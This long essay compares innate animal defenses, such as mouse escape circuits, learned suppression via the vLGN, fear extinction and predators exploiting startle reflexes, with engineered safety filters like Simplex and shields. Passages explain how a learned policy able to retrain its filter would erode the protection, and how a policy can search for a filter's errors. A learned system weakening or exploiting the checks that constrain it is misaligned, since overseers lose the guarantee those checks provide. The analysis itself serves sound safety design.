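### Protecting a young animal

An innate defense also protects a learner before it has learned anything. This matters because an animal caught by a hawk would rarely survive to learn from it. The mice fled from the first looming disc they saw, and the young rats had working reflexes before they could learn. Both findings are good evidence that some innate responses precede learning.

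We have less evidence that innate defenses shape what an animal later learns. It seems likely, because a mouse that runs to its nest has different experiences from one that stays in the open. For instance, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had stayed under the shadow. The drawbacks of fleeing could also act like a penalty for shield overrides and teach the mouse to avoid exposed places.

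The closest evidence comes from mice in Branco's laboratory that learned to flee from a place where they had often seen a disc. But the disc and the flight usually occurred together, so the experiment doesn't show which one the mice learned from.

A direct test would follow Hamilton and colleagues' design. Researchers would silence the escape circuit in some young animals while the animals learned about their surroundings, then compare them with animals whose circuit had worked all along. The experiments on the superior colliculus and periaqueductal gray silenced them only temporarily, in mice that had grown up with both working.

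It would also be hard to switch off an animal's innate defense and test only what it has learned. Activity in the colliculus predicted the learned flights as well as the innate ones, so silencing the colliculus might remove both. Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, could switch off the filter and leave the policy unchanged.

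## Can learned systems change or switch off an innate defense?

Innate defenses may shape what an animal learns, and experience can also suppress an innate response, amplify it or direct it toward a particular place. In the threshold model of escape, a mouse flees when its threat level x reaches the threshold θ. Suppression makes θ harder to reach, amplification makes it easier to reach, and direction determines where the mouse runs.

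### Learning to ignore a shadow

To study suppression, Lenzi and colleagues needed mice that reliably fled, and they found that housing mice alone for two to seven days was enough. The 44 mice housed this way ran from an overhead disc in 125 of 132 trials, whereas mice housed in a group ran in 26 of 45.

The researchers then confined other solitary mice to the area under the screen and showed them 24 discs, one every 40 seconds, starting faint and gradually increasing in contrast. Nothing bad happened to the mice. When 59 of them later saw the standard disc, they fled in only 6 of 177 trials and never froze. Four mice tested two weeks after the training still did not flee in any of their 12 trials.

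The training did not make the mice generally fearless. They still fled from a burst of noise in 11 of 12 trials, about as often as untrained mice, and they still retreated from a live cricket, which often alarms a mouse that has never encountered one.

Recent threats made the training less effective. Six mice saw three high-contrast discs within 12 minutes before the training and fled every time. Afterward they still fled in 13 of 18 trials. Another six that saw the same three discs a day before the training fled in 4 of 18 trials afterward. Mice with no earlier test fled in 1 of 30 trials.

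The two groups with an earlier test had seen the same number of discs, so the number alone cannot explain the difference between them. Lenzi and colleagues propose that recent threats and escapes continually update the decision to flee. But the mice fled from all the early discs, so we can't tell whether seeing the discs or running from them mattered more.

### Where the brain stores the change

Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, looked for the part of the brain that changes. If mice can reach a shelter, they often keep fleeing from high-contrast discs over many repetitions and several days. The researchers therefore adapted Lenzi and colleagues' faster method:

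1. In the learning phase, a barrier blocks the way to the shelter while discs of increasing contrast appear 90 seconds apart.
2. In the test phase, the researchers remove the barrier, show 6 to 10 discs at full contrast and count how often the mouse flees.

After the learning phase, ordinary mice rarely fled in the test. The researchers repeated the procedure while using light to silence a group of higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that do more complex processing than the primary visual cortex. Untrained mice still fled as usual when these areas were silenced. Silencing them during the learning phase prevented the mice from learning to suppress their escapes, but silencing them only after learning made no clear difference.

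The mice therefore needed the visual cortex to learn but not to use what they had learned, so the memory had to be somewhere else. One candidate was the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region below the cortex that receives signals from the retina and the visual cortex. Most of its neurons are inhibitory, and some of them inhibit the superior colliculus, where the escape circuit begins to respond to a looming disc.

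The table lists the main tests. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.

| Treatment | When | Treated mice | Control mice | Result in the test | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence higher visual areas | During learning | 7 | 6 | Still fled | 0.003 |
| Silence higher visual areas | After learning | 8 | 6 | Rarely fled | 0.222 |
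| Silence their connections to the vLGN | During learning | 11 | 8 | Still fled | 0.003 |
| Silence their connections to the colliculus | During learning | 6 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.856 |
| Silence the primary visual cortex's connections to the vLGN | During learning | 7 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.973 |
| Silence the vLGN | After learning | 9 | 7 | Fled again | 0.005 |
| Destroy vLGN neurons that receive input from higher visual areas | Before learning | 11 | 7 | Fled more than controls | 0.039 |
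| Destroy vLGN neurons that receive input from the primary visual cortex | Before learning | 7 | 7 | Rarely fled | 0.886 |

Experiments with groups this small could miss a modest effect, so a high P value does not prove that a treatment did nothing. Still, the results consistently point to one pathway, from the higher visual areas to the vLGN.

The test that silenced the vLGN after learning is hard to interpret by itself, because silencing the vLGN might make any mouse more fearful, whatever it had learned. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* reports that suppressing the vLGN's inhibitory neurons with a drug raised the probability of fleeing a faint disc from 37 to 82 percent, and that the mice also spent more time in the shelter.

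Mederos and colleagues addressed this problem by targeting only the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. When they activated these neurons in six mice that had never learned to ignore the discs, the mice stopped fleeing from them (P = 0.004). Destroying the same neurons before training made mice worse at learning to suppress their escapes.

Recordings from 520 vLGN neurons in nine mice showed the change directly. After learning, 29 percent of the neurons responded more strongly to the disc, 13 percent responded less strongly and the rest did not change. Most of the neurons that the higher visual areas excited responded more strongly. Their stronger response remained even when the researchers switched off the input from the cortex. It also came within 0.3 seconds of the disc's appearance, while mice took 1.7 seconds on average to flee, so running could not have caused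 it.

The strengthening depends on endocannabinoids, signaling molecules that can reduce the inhibition a neuron receives. In brain slices from trained mice, the relevant vLGN neurons received inhibitory signals less often than in slices from untrained mice (P = 0.002), although each signal was about as strong. With less inhibition, these neurons respond more to the disc. They are inhibitory themselves, so they inhibit the colliculus more and the mouse stays put.

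Experiments with drugs supported this explanation. Mice did not learn to suppress their escapes if the researchers blocked the production of endocannabinoids in the vLGN (six mice), the endocannabinoid receptor (seven mice) or another receptor that can trigger endocannabinoid release (15 mice). All three groups fled significantly more than 13 mice given salt water. A drug that activated the endocannabinoid receptor suppressed escapes for a long time without any training.

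Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that few other studies have linked a change in the brain so directly to a change in behavior after experience (*Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*). Another outside researcher suggested extending the work to other threats and senses.

The word "overwriting" in the paper's title may be too strong. Trained mice fled again as soon as the researchers silenced the vLGN, and stopped fleeing when the silencing ended. The escape circuit evidently still worked, and learning had added a brake to it. But because silencing the vLGN also makes untrained mice more likely to flee, this result can't show that the rest of the circuit was unchanged. Mederos and colleagues think changes in the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray may also contribute.

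### A brake on one threat or on all of them

The periaqueductal gray has its own inhibitory neurons, which fire steadily and help set the threshold for escape. Stempel and colleagues described these neurons in 2024 but left open whether learning to ignore a threat changes how fast they fire. The neurons act on the cells that start flight, which receive threat signals from several sources, including the colliculus and the hypothalamus. Stronger inhibition should therefore make the mouse less responsive to every kind of threat.

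In the threshold model, flights from a single kind of disc cannot reveal whether the gain g or the threshold θ has changed. Without noise, both whether a mouse flees from a steady stimulus and how long it takes to start depend only on the ratio θ/A, where A = g·s·τ is the upper limit of the threat level. Halving the gain for the disc therefore has the same effect as doubling the threshold.

Playing a noise can distinguish a higher threshold for fleeing from a lower gain for looming discs, because only a higher threshold would make the mouse slower or less likely to flee from the noise. Lenzi and colleagues' trained mice fled from the noise about as often as untrained ones, which fits a change in the visual pathway better than a general change in the threshold. The evidence is limited because only four trained mice heard the noise, and it may have been alarming enough to trigger flight even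 with a somewhat higher threshold.

### Learned cues that strengthen a response

Learning can also make an innate response stronger, as in the classic example of fear-potentiated startle. Researchers first give a rat a mild foot shock whenever a cue, such as a light, comes on. Later they play a sudden loud noise with or without the cue. The rat startles either way, but more strongly when the cue is present.

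According to Davis's *Neural Systems Involved in Fear and Anxiety Measured With Fear-Potentiated Startle*, signals about the cue and the shock reach the basolateral part of the amygdala. It then signals the central and medial parts, which affect the startle pathway in the brainstem. Davis describes the route from the amygdala to the startle neurons as indirect, whereas earlier work had proposed a direct connection. Rats with a damaged amygdala no longer startle more when the cue is present, so the amygdala is essential to this effect.

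The amygdala can strengthen or trigger several other responses in the same way. *The Role of the Amygdala in Fear and Anxiety* (Davis, 1992) charts its outputs to different targets. One leads to the periaqueductal gray and produces freezing, another leads to the hypothalamus and raises heart rate and blood pressure, and another makes the animal pant. Because a rat already has these responses, it only has to learn that the light predicts a shock, and that single association can engage many of them.

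A bad experience can also make animals more defensive toward things that had no connection with it. In experiments reported in *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, male mice met a small robotic beetle that moved erratically but did not hurt them. Some then received a foot shock they could not escape. When these mice met the beetle again 7 and 21 days later, they fled from it more often than before and, if they could see it coming, from farther away. Mice that spent the same time in the shock box without a shock did not flee more often.

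This change depended on neurons that connect the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the striatum and the colliculus. Inhibiting them during the shock prevented the lasting change in escape. The beetle was as harmless after the shock as before, so these mice had three weeks of additional false alarms.

### Extinguished fear can return

If a tone no longer comes with a shock, a rat gradually stops freezing when it hears the tone. Psychologists call this extinction. Lebron (2004) explains that freezing stays low for several days but returns to its original level if enough time passes. Extinction therefore adds a new memory that competes with the old one for control of behavior, rather than erasing the fear.

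Quirk, Russo and colleagues tested whether part of the prefrontal cortex helps the new memory override the fear memory in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in the Recovery of Extinguished Fear* (2000). They destroyed most of the infralimbic area, a small region in the lower prefrontal cortex, in 11 rats. A comparison group of 11 had similar surgery without the damage. After recovering, the rats heard seven tones that each ended with a shock. An hour later they heard 15 tones without shocks, and both groups stopped freezing equally well.

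The difference appeared the next day, when Quirk and colleagues played the tone again and measured how much of the freezing came back. The undamaged rats showed 27 percent of the freezing they had learned, and the damaged rats showed 86 percent. Another 11 rats that had never had extinction training showed 89 percent. Six rats whose damage spared some or all of the rear of the infralimbic area showed only 20 percent.

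The rats without an infralimbic area could therefore learn to stop freezing, but a day later they behaved almost as if they had never learned it. The experiment can't show whether the infralimbic area helps to store the extinction memory or to recall it, because the damage was present throughout. The damaged rats did stop freezing faster on the second day than on the first, which suggests part of the memory had survived. Giustino and Maren (2015), in *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction of Fear*, describe extinction memories in general as fragile.

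Learning to ignore a looming disc seems to last longer than learning to suppress a learned fear. Lenzi and colleagues saw no recovery of the escape response after two weeks, though they tested only four mice. The two kinds of learning probably use different circuits. The trained mice in Mederos and colleagues' experiment didn't need the higher visual areas to suppress their escapes, whereas rats without an infralimbic area failed to keep suppressing a learned fear overnight.

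### Running to a remembered shelter

Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, found that threatened mice run to safety rather than simply away from the threat. They put mice in a circular arena with 20 holes, one of which led to a shelter. After the mice had explored for seven minutes, a disc appeared either directly above the mouse or between it and the shelter. The mice ran to the shelter in both cases, even when they had to run toward the disc. They started within about 0.2 seconds on average and turned their heads toward the shelter before they ran.

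The mice were relying on memory to find the shelter. When the researchers rotated the outer part of the arena along with the nearby landmarks, all eight mice ran to where the shelter had been. In another test, the researchers removed the shelter from the middle of the arena. The mice still ran to the middle and stopped there, although mice normally avoid open spaces. A single visit to the shelter, as short as 18 seconds, was enough for a mouse to find its way back.

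The mice could also update the memory. After the researchers moved the shelter and the mice had visited its new location, four of nine ran there at the next threat. The others ran to the old location, but most then went straight on to the new one. All nine eventually chose the new location consistently, after about four trials on average.

Memory also affected whether the mice fled at all. When the shelter was closed and a disc grew slowly overhead, they froze in 95 percent of trials and fled in 5 percent. They began fleeing again after the researchers reopened the shelter. Mice in the open always fled from a threatening sound, but mice already inside a shelter fled from it in only 6 percent of trials.

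Finding a good route could be harder than remembering a location, because a mouse might not survive a bad choice. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) found in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* that mice prefer paths that are short and point toward the shelter. The mice did this at their first threat, after about ten minutes of exploring, so they did not need to practice escaping. The preference seems to be innate, but mice have to learn the layout of the paths.

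Besides the retrosplenial cortex, aiming seems to involve the hippocampus, a part of the forebrain important for remembering places. *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses* reports that silencing a pathway from the hippocampus to the hypothalamus impaired flight to a shelter.

### What if a policy could retrain its filter?

A mouse's brain can change its own defenses in all three ways, but a learned policy behind a Simplex decision module or a shield cannot. To see why engineers forbid it, suppose the policy controlling the robot arm could adjust the braking program.

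If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop and the program assumes a hand moves at most 2 meters per second, the program allows for 40 centimeters of hand movement. Each stop delays the arm, which lowers the policy's total reward. Reducing the assumed maximum to 1 meter per second would cut the allowance to 20 centimeters and make stops rarer, so training would tend to favor the change. But a hand moving at 1.5 meters per second would cover 30 centimeters before the arm stopped, and the arm could hit it.

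A policy that retrains its filter could permanently weaken the protection, even though every command would still pass through the filter, as the no-bypass rule requires. The rule therefore protects people only if the policy also cannot alter the filter. In a subsumption robot, a higher layer can briefly suppress a protective layer but leaves it unchanged. Mederos and colleagues' mice are closer to the retrained filter, because their escapes stayed suppressed even when the higher visual areas that had guided the learning were silent.

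The safety proof fails for the same reason. If the policy can change what the monitor accepts, acceptance no longer shows that an action will keep the system in the recoverable region. The monitor might still work well, but we would have to trust the policy's training to know that.

An animal benefits considerably from being able to modify its defenses. Most shadows are harmless, and a mouse that learns this stops wasting effort on them. The mouse also has to adjust its own threshold, since no engineer can do it. Mice have some safeguards against learning too much, since what they learn is specific to one kind of threat and a recent scare makes it harder to learn to suppress the defense.

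But a mouse can learn to ignore an apparent threat on little evidence. If we treat Lenzi and colleagues' 24 harmless discs as independent trials, they rule out only attack rates above about 12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A real hawk could still be dangerous to a mouse that had learned to ignore such discs.

Some forms of learning would leave the proof intact. A learned component could safely make the monitor stricter, because the original monitor would also accept every action that still passed, and the fallback would be unchanged. The equivalent of fear-potentiated startle would therefore reduce performance but not safety. Letting a learned component choose the fallback is riskier because what it has learned may be wrong, as when a mouse runs to a shelter that is no longer there. Black-Box Simplex checks each complete plan, so the system can stay safe even when the fallback proposes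 an unsafe one.

### Who can change an engineered filter?

Engineers have built several kinds of adaptation into the designs described so far, and the designs differ in who or what makes the changes.

| Design | What can change | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm's braking program | The assumed speed of a person | Engineers |
| Water tank's shield | The safety rule and the model of the tank | Engineers, who then recompute the shield |
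| Neural Simplex rover | The learned policy, while the decision module stays fixed | A training program, using the policy's unsafe proposals |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Which recoverable region applies | The robot's software, choosing among regions that engineers computed in advance |
| FAITH | The filter itself | A training program, using experience that the policy helps to produce |

The Neural Simplex rover's policy learns from overrides but can't change the rule that triggers them, whereas learning in the mouse can change the innate defense.

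The delivery robot's filter adapts while the robot is driving, but only within limits that engineers set beforehand. The learned driver can't add a recoverable region or enlarge an existing one. A wrong estimate of the path's curvature could still make the filter select the wrong region, so the estimate has to be reliable too.

FAITH is the closest of these designs to the mouse, because its filter learns alongside the policy. The policy does not control the filter directly, but its actions affect which situations the filter learns from, so FAITH keeps old examples of danger. A developer who retrains a filter separately must also keep the policy's recent good behavior from crowding dangerous cases out of the training data.

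## When should an override fire, and what do false alarms cost?

A mouse that has learned to ignore harmless discs has fewer false alarms, but it is also more likely to miss a real hawk. An engineer who makes a filter less likely to intervene accepts the same trade-off. If we can quantify both kinds of error, we can calculate where to set the threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose that an override always costs C, perhaps in lost time, and completely prevents a loss L if the danger is real. Let p be the probability of danger. Overriding then costs C, while not overriding costs pL on average. Overriding is cheaper when C < pL, or

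p > C/L.

If the loss is 100 times the cost of an override, C, the threshold is 1 percent. Over 100 occasions when the probability of danger is exactly 1 percent, overriding every time costs 100C and produces 99 false alarms on average. Never overriding leads to one loss on average, which also costs 100C, so the two choices break even. At 2 percent, an average of 98 of the 100 overrides are false alarms, but overriding every time is still the better choice because it prevents losses of 200C at a cost of 100C.

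The threshold is higher if the override doesn't always work, doubling to 2 percent if it prevents the loss only half the time. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gives a general version, in which a defense is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm by more than the losses it causes. The reduction can depend on the type of danger. Brilot et al. (2012) point out that extra vigilance against one bird of prey may work equally well against another but do nothing against a cat.

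### The smoke detector principle

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that healthy bodies produce so much unnecessary anxiety, pain and coughing because a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat. People put up with a smoke detector that responds to burnt toast because a missed fire would be far worse. Johnson et al. (2013) describe this bias toward the less harmful error as a general principle of engineering.

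In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that could be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a lion loses the animal 10,000, so it should flee if the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. If every noise were right at that threshold, 99 percent of flights would be false alarms, which is the overall rate Nesse gives. The actual rate is lower because some noises are much more likely to come from a lion.

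In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates the overall share for several cases. He assumes that the loudness of harmless noises and that of dangerous ones follow overlapping bell curves. The "gap" in the table is the distance between the curves' averages, in standard deviations.

| L/C | Noises made by predators | Gap | Predators missed | Harmless noises that cause flight | Flights that are false alarms |
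|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.4% | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.0004% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% |

The 21 percent in the last row follows from Nesse's formula. He writes that this figure would stay at 91 percent, but 91 percent doesn't fit his result of 65 percent in the next column.

If the gap between harmless noises and predator noises is fixed, moving the threshold can reduce false alarms only by increasing missed predators, or the reverse. A wider gap makes the noises easier to tell apart, so the animal ignores most of the harmless ones and still misses very few predators. Better sensors can likewise help a filter reduce both kinds of error.

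Even minor precautions can together do more harm than good. Nesse's example is the ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that a fire truck will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### How close should a predator get?

A threat usually becomes more dangerous as it approaches, so an animal also has to decide when to leave. In 1986, the biologists Ydenberg and Dill proposed that an animal that has noticed a predator lets it approach until the risk of staying outweighs what the animal would lose by leaving. Biologists call the distance between them at that point the flight initiation distance.

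This is the cost rule with a probability that depends on distance. Suppose a predator d meters away has a 1/d chance of catching an animal that stays where it is, and L is 100C. The animal should flee when the predator is 100 meters away. If it is eating something especially good, so that leaving costs 2C, it should wait until the predator is 50 meters away.

According to Blumstein et al. (2016), research has "overwhelmingly supported" the idea that animals weigh what they lose by escaping against what they gain. *Flight initiation distance is differentially sensitive to the costs of staying* (2009) tested this in degus, small burrowing rodents. The researchers varied the amount of extra food, which changed what a degu lost by leaving, and the distance from the food to the nearest burrow, which changed the risk of staying. People then approached the degus to simulate predators. Degus farther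 from a burrow fled while the person was still farther away, and the effect of food depended on the distance to the burrow.

*Water body type and group size affect the flight initiation distance* reports that waterbirds in southeast Norway took flight when a boat was between 10 and 519 meters away, with an average of 145 meters. The average was 192 meters on lakes and 123 on rivers, and larger groups left earlier. Differences in risk and in what birds lose by fleeing could explain this variation, but lakes and rivers also differ in many other ways, so the survey is a weaker test of that explanation than the degu experiment.

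The waterbirds also left earlier when the boat started from farther away. Part of this pattern is automatic, since a bird can't flee at 200 meters from a boat that started at 100. But Cooper and Blumstein (2014) suggest that an animal should also leave sooner because monitoring a predator is itself a burden and a long approach may make the predator seem more dangerous.

Monitoring is worthwhile only if the animal can safely wait for more information. In the model in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, when a predator is likely enough to be present, the animal does best to take evasive action immediately. This is one reason for having a fast, automatic defense.

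### What false alarms cost

*False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* (Gray and Webster, 2023) reports that false alarms are common in insects, amphibians, fish, mammals and birds. A greylag goose loses an average of 19 minutes of foraging to each false alarm, according to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*.

If animals weigh the energy needed to flee against the risk of ignoring a real threat, they should have fewer false alarms when fleeing takes more energy. *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers* (Beauchamp, 2010) examined this prediction in small shorebirds that gain weight during stops on their migration. False alarms were less common later in the stop, when the birds were heavier and needed more energy to take off. The result is in the predicted direction, but other things may also have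 changed during the stop.

A shield or Simplex controller with a full proof overrides whenever its model allows an unpreventable violation, however unlikely, instead of using the cost rule. It acts as if the loss were infinite and the threshold zero. Engineers don't have to estimate the probability of danger, but they have to accept more false alarms, such as those from the water tank's shield.

Safety margins add more false alarms. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common kind of margin, which allows for the fastest possible change before the next check. With such a margin, the robot approaching a wall might brake a step earlier than necessary.

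The trade-off can also be hidden in a sensor setting. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot estimates the curvature of its path by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Using 5 waypoints on each side makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which causes false alarms. Using 30 smooths out the noise, but the robot can then miss a sharp bend. The researchers chose 30 for the physical robot, which still had at least one false alarm, lasting a single control step, when the navigation software recalculated the path.

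### Chattering and hysteresis

Suppose a filter takes control when a robot is less than 1 meter from a wall and returns it when the robot is farther away. If the robot is about 1 meter from the wall and its sensor reading jitters by a centimeter, control could switch at almost every check. Engineers call this chattering. Jäger and colleagues note that it makes control less smooth and wears out the parts that move the machine. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) adds that switching schemes can behave chaotically.

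*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that chattering can also make a system unstable when each controller would be stable by itself. In a hypothetical case, two controllers each let an error grow by 10 percent during their first half second in charge and then reduce it to zero. If control switches every half second, neither controller stays in charge long enough to reduce the error. After ten switches, the error is about 2.6 times its original size.

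The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for taking and returning control. If the filter takes control at 1 meter but returns it only at 1.2 meters, a one-centimeter jitter can't make it switch repeatedly. The Neural Simplex rover works this way. Another is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in charge for a set period after each switch. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that engineers can combine the two.

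*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses a return rule that also depends on how fast the situation is changing. One of its two conditions is

h ≥ m · η · |dh/dt|.

Here h is the safety margin, η is the length of a time step, and m is the number of steps the engineers want without another override. If the margin changes at 2 meters per second, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and m is 5, the margin must be at least 1 meter. This condition doesn't have to be exact, because the decision module can always take control again.

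Too much hysteresis also makes control worse. *Passively Adaptive Radiative Switch for Thermoregulation in Buildings* (2023) simulated a heat switch with a target of 18 °C. The switch held that temperature throughout the day without hysteresis, but with 15 °C of hysteresis the temperature rose above 25 °C. Similarly, in a Simplex system, a return rule that is too strict keeps the fallback controller running long after the danger has passed.

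Some systems already have a large enough gap between the conditions for taking over and for returning control. Jäger and colleagues tried three hysteresis settings on their simulated delivery robot and found no systematic difference. The fallback already took over near the edge of a large region and returned control only inside a smaller one, so the extra hysteresis had little effect.

### Defenses that outlast their trigger

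Animals also remain defensive after a threat disappears. Cooper and Blumstein (2015) list hiding time and the delay before emerging among the main terms in escape research. A mouse's escape resembles hysteresis because it starts when the perceived threat reaches a threshold but normally continues until the mouse reaches its shelter. If the mouse turned back as soon as the threat disappeared, it would use energy without gaining much protection.

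Engineers use hysteresis mainly to prevent chattering, but an animal may stay hidden because a hawk that has flown out of sight could still be nearby, which keeps the probability of danger above C/L. A single threshold is then enough to explain the delay. If an animal hides for ten minutes, we can't tell from that alone whether it also has a lower threshold for coming out or a minimum hiding time.

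A threat can also lower the threshold for the next response. Nesse argues that each attack by a predator is evidence that more are likely, so the animal should become easier to alarm. He suggests that panic disorder may be a runaway version of this process, in which each panic attack is a false alarm that lowers the threshold as real danger would and makes another attack more likely.

### Limits of the cost rule

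The cost rule requires estimates of the probability and the loss, and both can be badly wrong. Nesse could find no data on how much the cues for real and false threats overlap in nature, and he says the harm from failing to flee is hard to measure. An engineer who underestimates a loss by a factor of ten will set the threshold ten times too high. Low probabilities also take a lot of data to check. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a danger has a probability below 1 percent takes about 300 independent trials without an incident, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

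The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up ten units of energy to reproduce. It uses one unit each time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages when a predator is present.

In the model, such an animal should flee less readily where predators are more common, even though a suspicious noise there is more likely to be a predator. An animal that hides has to make up the lost meal later, when it will be in just as much danger. Making up the meal is therefore riskier in a dangerous place, and the future that hiding protects is worth less.

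For example, if the chance of danger is 10 percent at every step, an animal with five units of energy has a 90.4 percent chance of eventually reproducing if it forages safely now, and an 85.6 percent chance if it hides. It should hide if a noise raises the probability of a predator above about 5.4 percent. The rule based on C and L still works for this one decision, but their values depend on all the later decisions. If the danger is likely to pass soon, the animal can hide more readily and eat afterward.

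The same could happen to a delivery robot on a crowded sidewalk. If it stops for every possible collision, it spends longer among pedestrians and has more encounters with them.

Alarms can also spread. If one bird takes off by mistake and 50 others follow, the flock wastes 51 flights. Nautilus describes research on reef fish that suggests animals cope with frequent alarms by becoming less sensitive to their neighbors.

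People may turn off an alarm that often goes off falsely, so nuisance activations matter a great deal in a fighter jet. Drugs can similarly block the body's defenses. Nesse thinks this is often safe because many of those responses are unnecessary, but suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

A less sensitive filter can prevent more harm if fewer users switch it off. Suppose one filter stops 99 percent of accidents while it is on, but 20 percent of users switch it off out of annoyance. If all users face the same risk, it prevents about 79 percent of accidents. A filter that stops only 90 percent, but that only 5 percent of users switch off, prevents 85.5 percent. Making the filter impossible to switch off solves only part of the problem, because users can still switch to another product, as a biologist might if an AI model's filter kept blocking harmless questions.

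## What happens when a fixed rule is exploited or sees too little?

The cost rule models danger as a chance event, but some predators deliberately trigger a defense when the response helps them. An engineered filter can fail in a related way when a learned policy has many chances to find one of the filter's errors. Neither an animal nor a filter can respond correctly to a difference it cannot detect.

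### A snake that startles fish

The tentacled snake lives in fresh water and eats only fish. It lies still with its neck bent into a J and waits for a fish to enter the space between its head and its body. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* (Catania, 2017) reports, based on high-speed video, that the snake moves part of its neck on the far side of the fish a few milliseconds before it strikes. This feint sends a pressure wave through the water and triggers the fish's C-start. The fish turns away from the wave, usually toward the snake's jaws.

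The fish has no time to correct the mistake. It can start to turn 6 milliseconds after the wave arrives and is fully bent within 25, about the time the snake's head takes to reach it. The Mauthner circuit also blocks the muscles that would bend the body the other way. In 120 strikes at fish lying roughly parallel to the snake's head, the fish turned toward the head 94 times, and some swam straight into the snake's mouth.

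If the fish is at a right angle to the jaws, a C-start carries it to one side. The snake still makes the feint, but it aims for where the fish's head is about to be. Adult snakes might have learned this from experience, so Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested newborns that he had fed dead fish by hand and that had never hunted a live one. He put ten of them in shallow water above a clear plastic sheet, with a minnow in a channel underneath. The sheet let the pressure wave through but kept the snakes from touching the fish.

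Each snake struck ten times. The minnow made a C-start in 88 of the 100 trials, and in 74 of those it turned away from the feint. On average, the snakes' heads passed 5.3 millimeters to the far side of where the minnow's head had been, the side it usually escaped to. When Catania replaced the plastic with glass, the wave no longer reached the minnow and it never startled. Two snakes tested this way still aimed about 6 millimeters to the side, so they were not following the fish's movement.

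The snake's strike is therefore also a fixed response and can also fail. When a fish turned toward the feint, the snake struck at empty water on the other side.

Catania used the same minnow in all these trials, and it never stopped startling, whereas Lenzi and colleagues' mice learned to ignore looming discs after seeing 24 of them. A single fish is weak evidence about fish in general, and Catania later found others that responded less readily through the plastic. Most of the snakes did learn, becoming reluctant to strike at a fish behind the barrier after about ten attempts, although they still struck at fish elsewhere.

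### Birds and bait collectors

Some insect-eating birds also frighten their prey into moving. The slate-throated redstart, a small warbler, hops along with its black-and-white tail spread and chases the insects that fly up. Mumme (2002), in *Scare Tactics in a Neotropical Warbler*, tested whether the white tips of the tail feathers matter. He caught breeding pairs in Costa Rica and blackened the white tips on one member of each pair with a permanent marker. He marked only feathers that were already black on its mate, so that both birds were handled the same way.

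The birds with darkened tails attacked an insect after 7.6 percent of their hops with the tail spread, compared with 20.9 percent for their mates. They also brought food to their nestlings less often. These results suggest that the white tips startle insects that would otherwise have stayed put.

*Exploitation of an ancient escape circuit by an avian predator* tested model redstarts on flies and found that contrast within the plumage and against the background was crucial to triggering escape. It suggests that the redstart's display exploits a circuit that detects looming objects and makes the fly flee. This response is the same kind of defense as a mouse's flight from a dark disc, but here it sends the fly into the air in front of the bird.

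People can exploit a fixed response too. Bait collectors in the Florida panhandle drive a wooden stake into the ground and rub it with iron. Hundreds of earthworms come to the surface and crawl away, and the collectors pick them up. Catania found evidence for a common belief, mentioned by Charles Darwin, that worms flee from shaking ground because they take it for a mole. Worms fled from a digging mole and from recordings of one, but only 6 of 900 surfaced during 25 minutes of heavy rain. Surfacing protects worms from moles, which do not chase prey above ground, but ants, beetles and lizards kill some worms before they can burrow back in.

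### Why the responses persist

The biologist Richard Dawkins calls this pattern the rare enemy effect. An uncommon predator can exploit a response because the response works against the common ones. Suppose that turning away from a disturbance raises a fish's chance of surviving an ordinary attack by 20 percentage points but lowers its chance of surviving a tentacled snake by 40. If q is the share of attacks that come from snakes, the response helps on average when

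20(1 − q) > 40q,

or when snakes make fewer than a third of the attacks. If they make one attack in a hundred, the response still raises the average chance of survival by 19.4 points, and natural selection has little reason to change it.

In his guide *Tentacled snakes*, Catania expects that fish would evolve a counter-adaptation if the snake became their main predator. This is a plausible explanation for why they have not done so, but it depends on the snakes being rare compared with other predators, which Catania considers likely but does not measure. He also notes that the escape response already varies a little. Fish occasionally turn toward an attack, which saves some of them from the snake.

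### Many tries at one filter

A safety filter can't depend on exploitation being rare in this way, because every action it checks comes from the same learned policy. If the policy tends to propose actions that the filter misjudges, the errors will be frequent.

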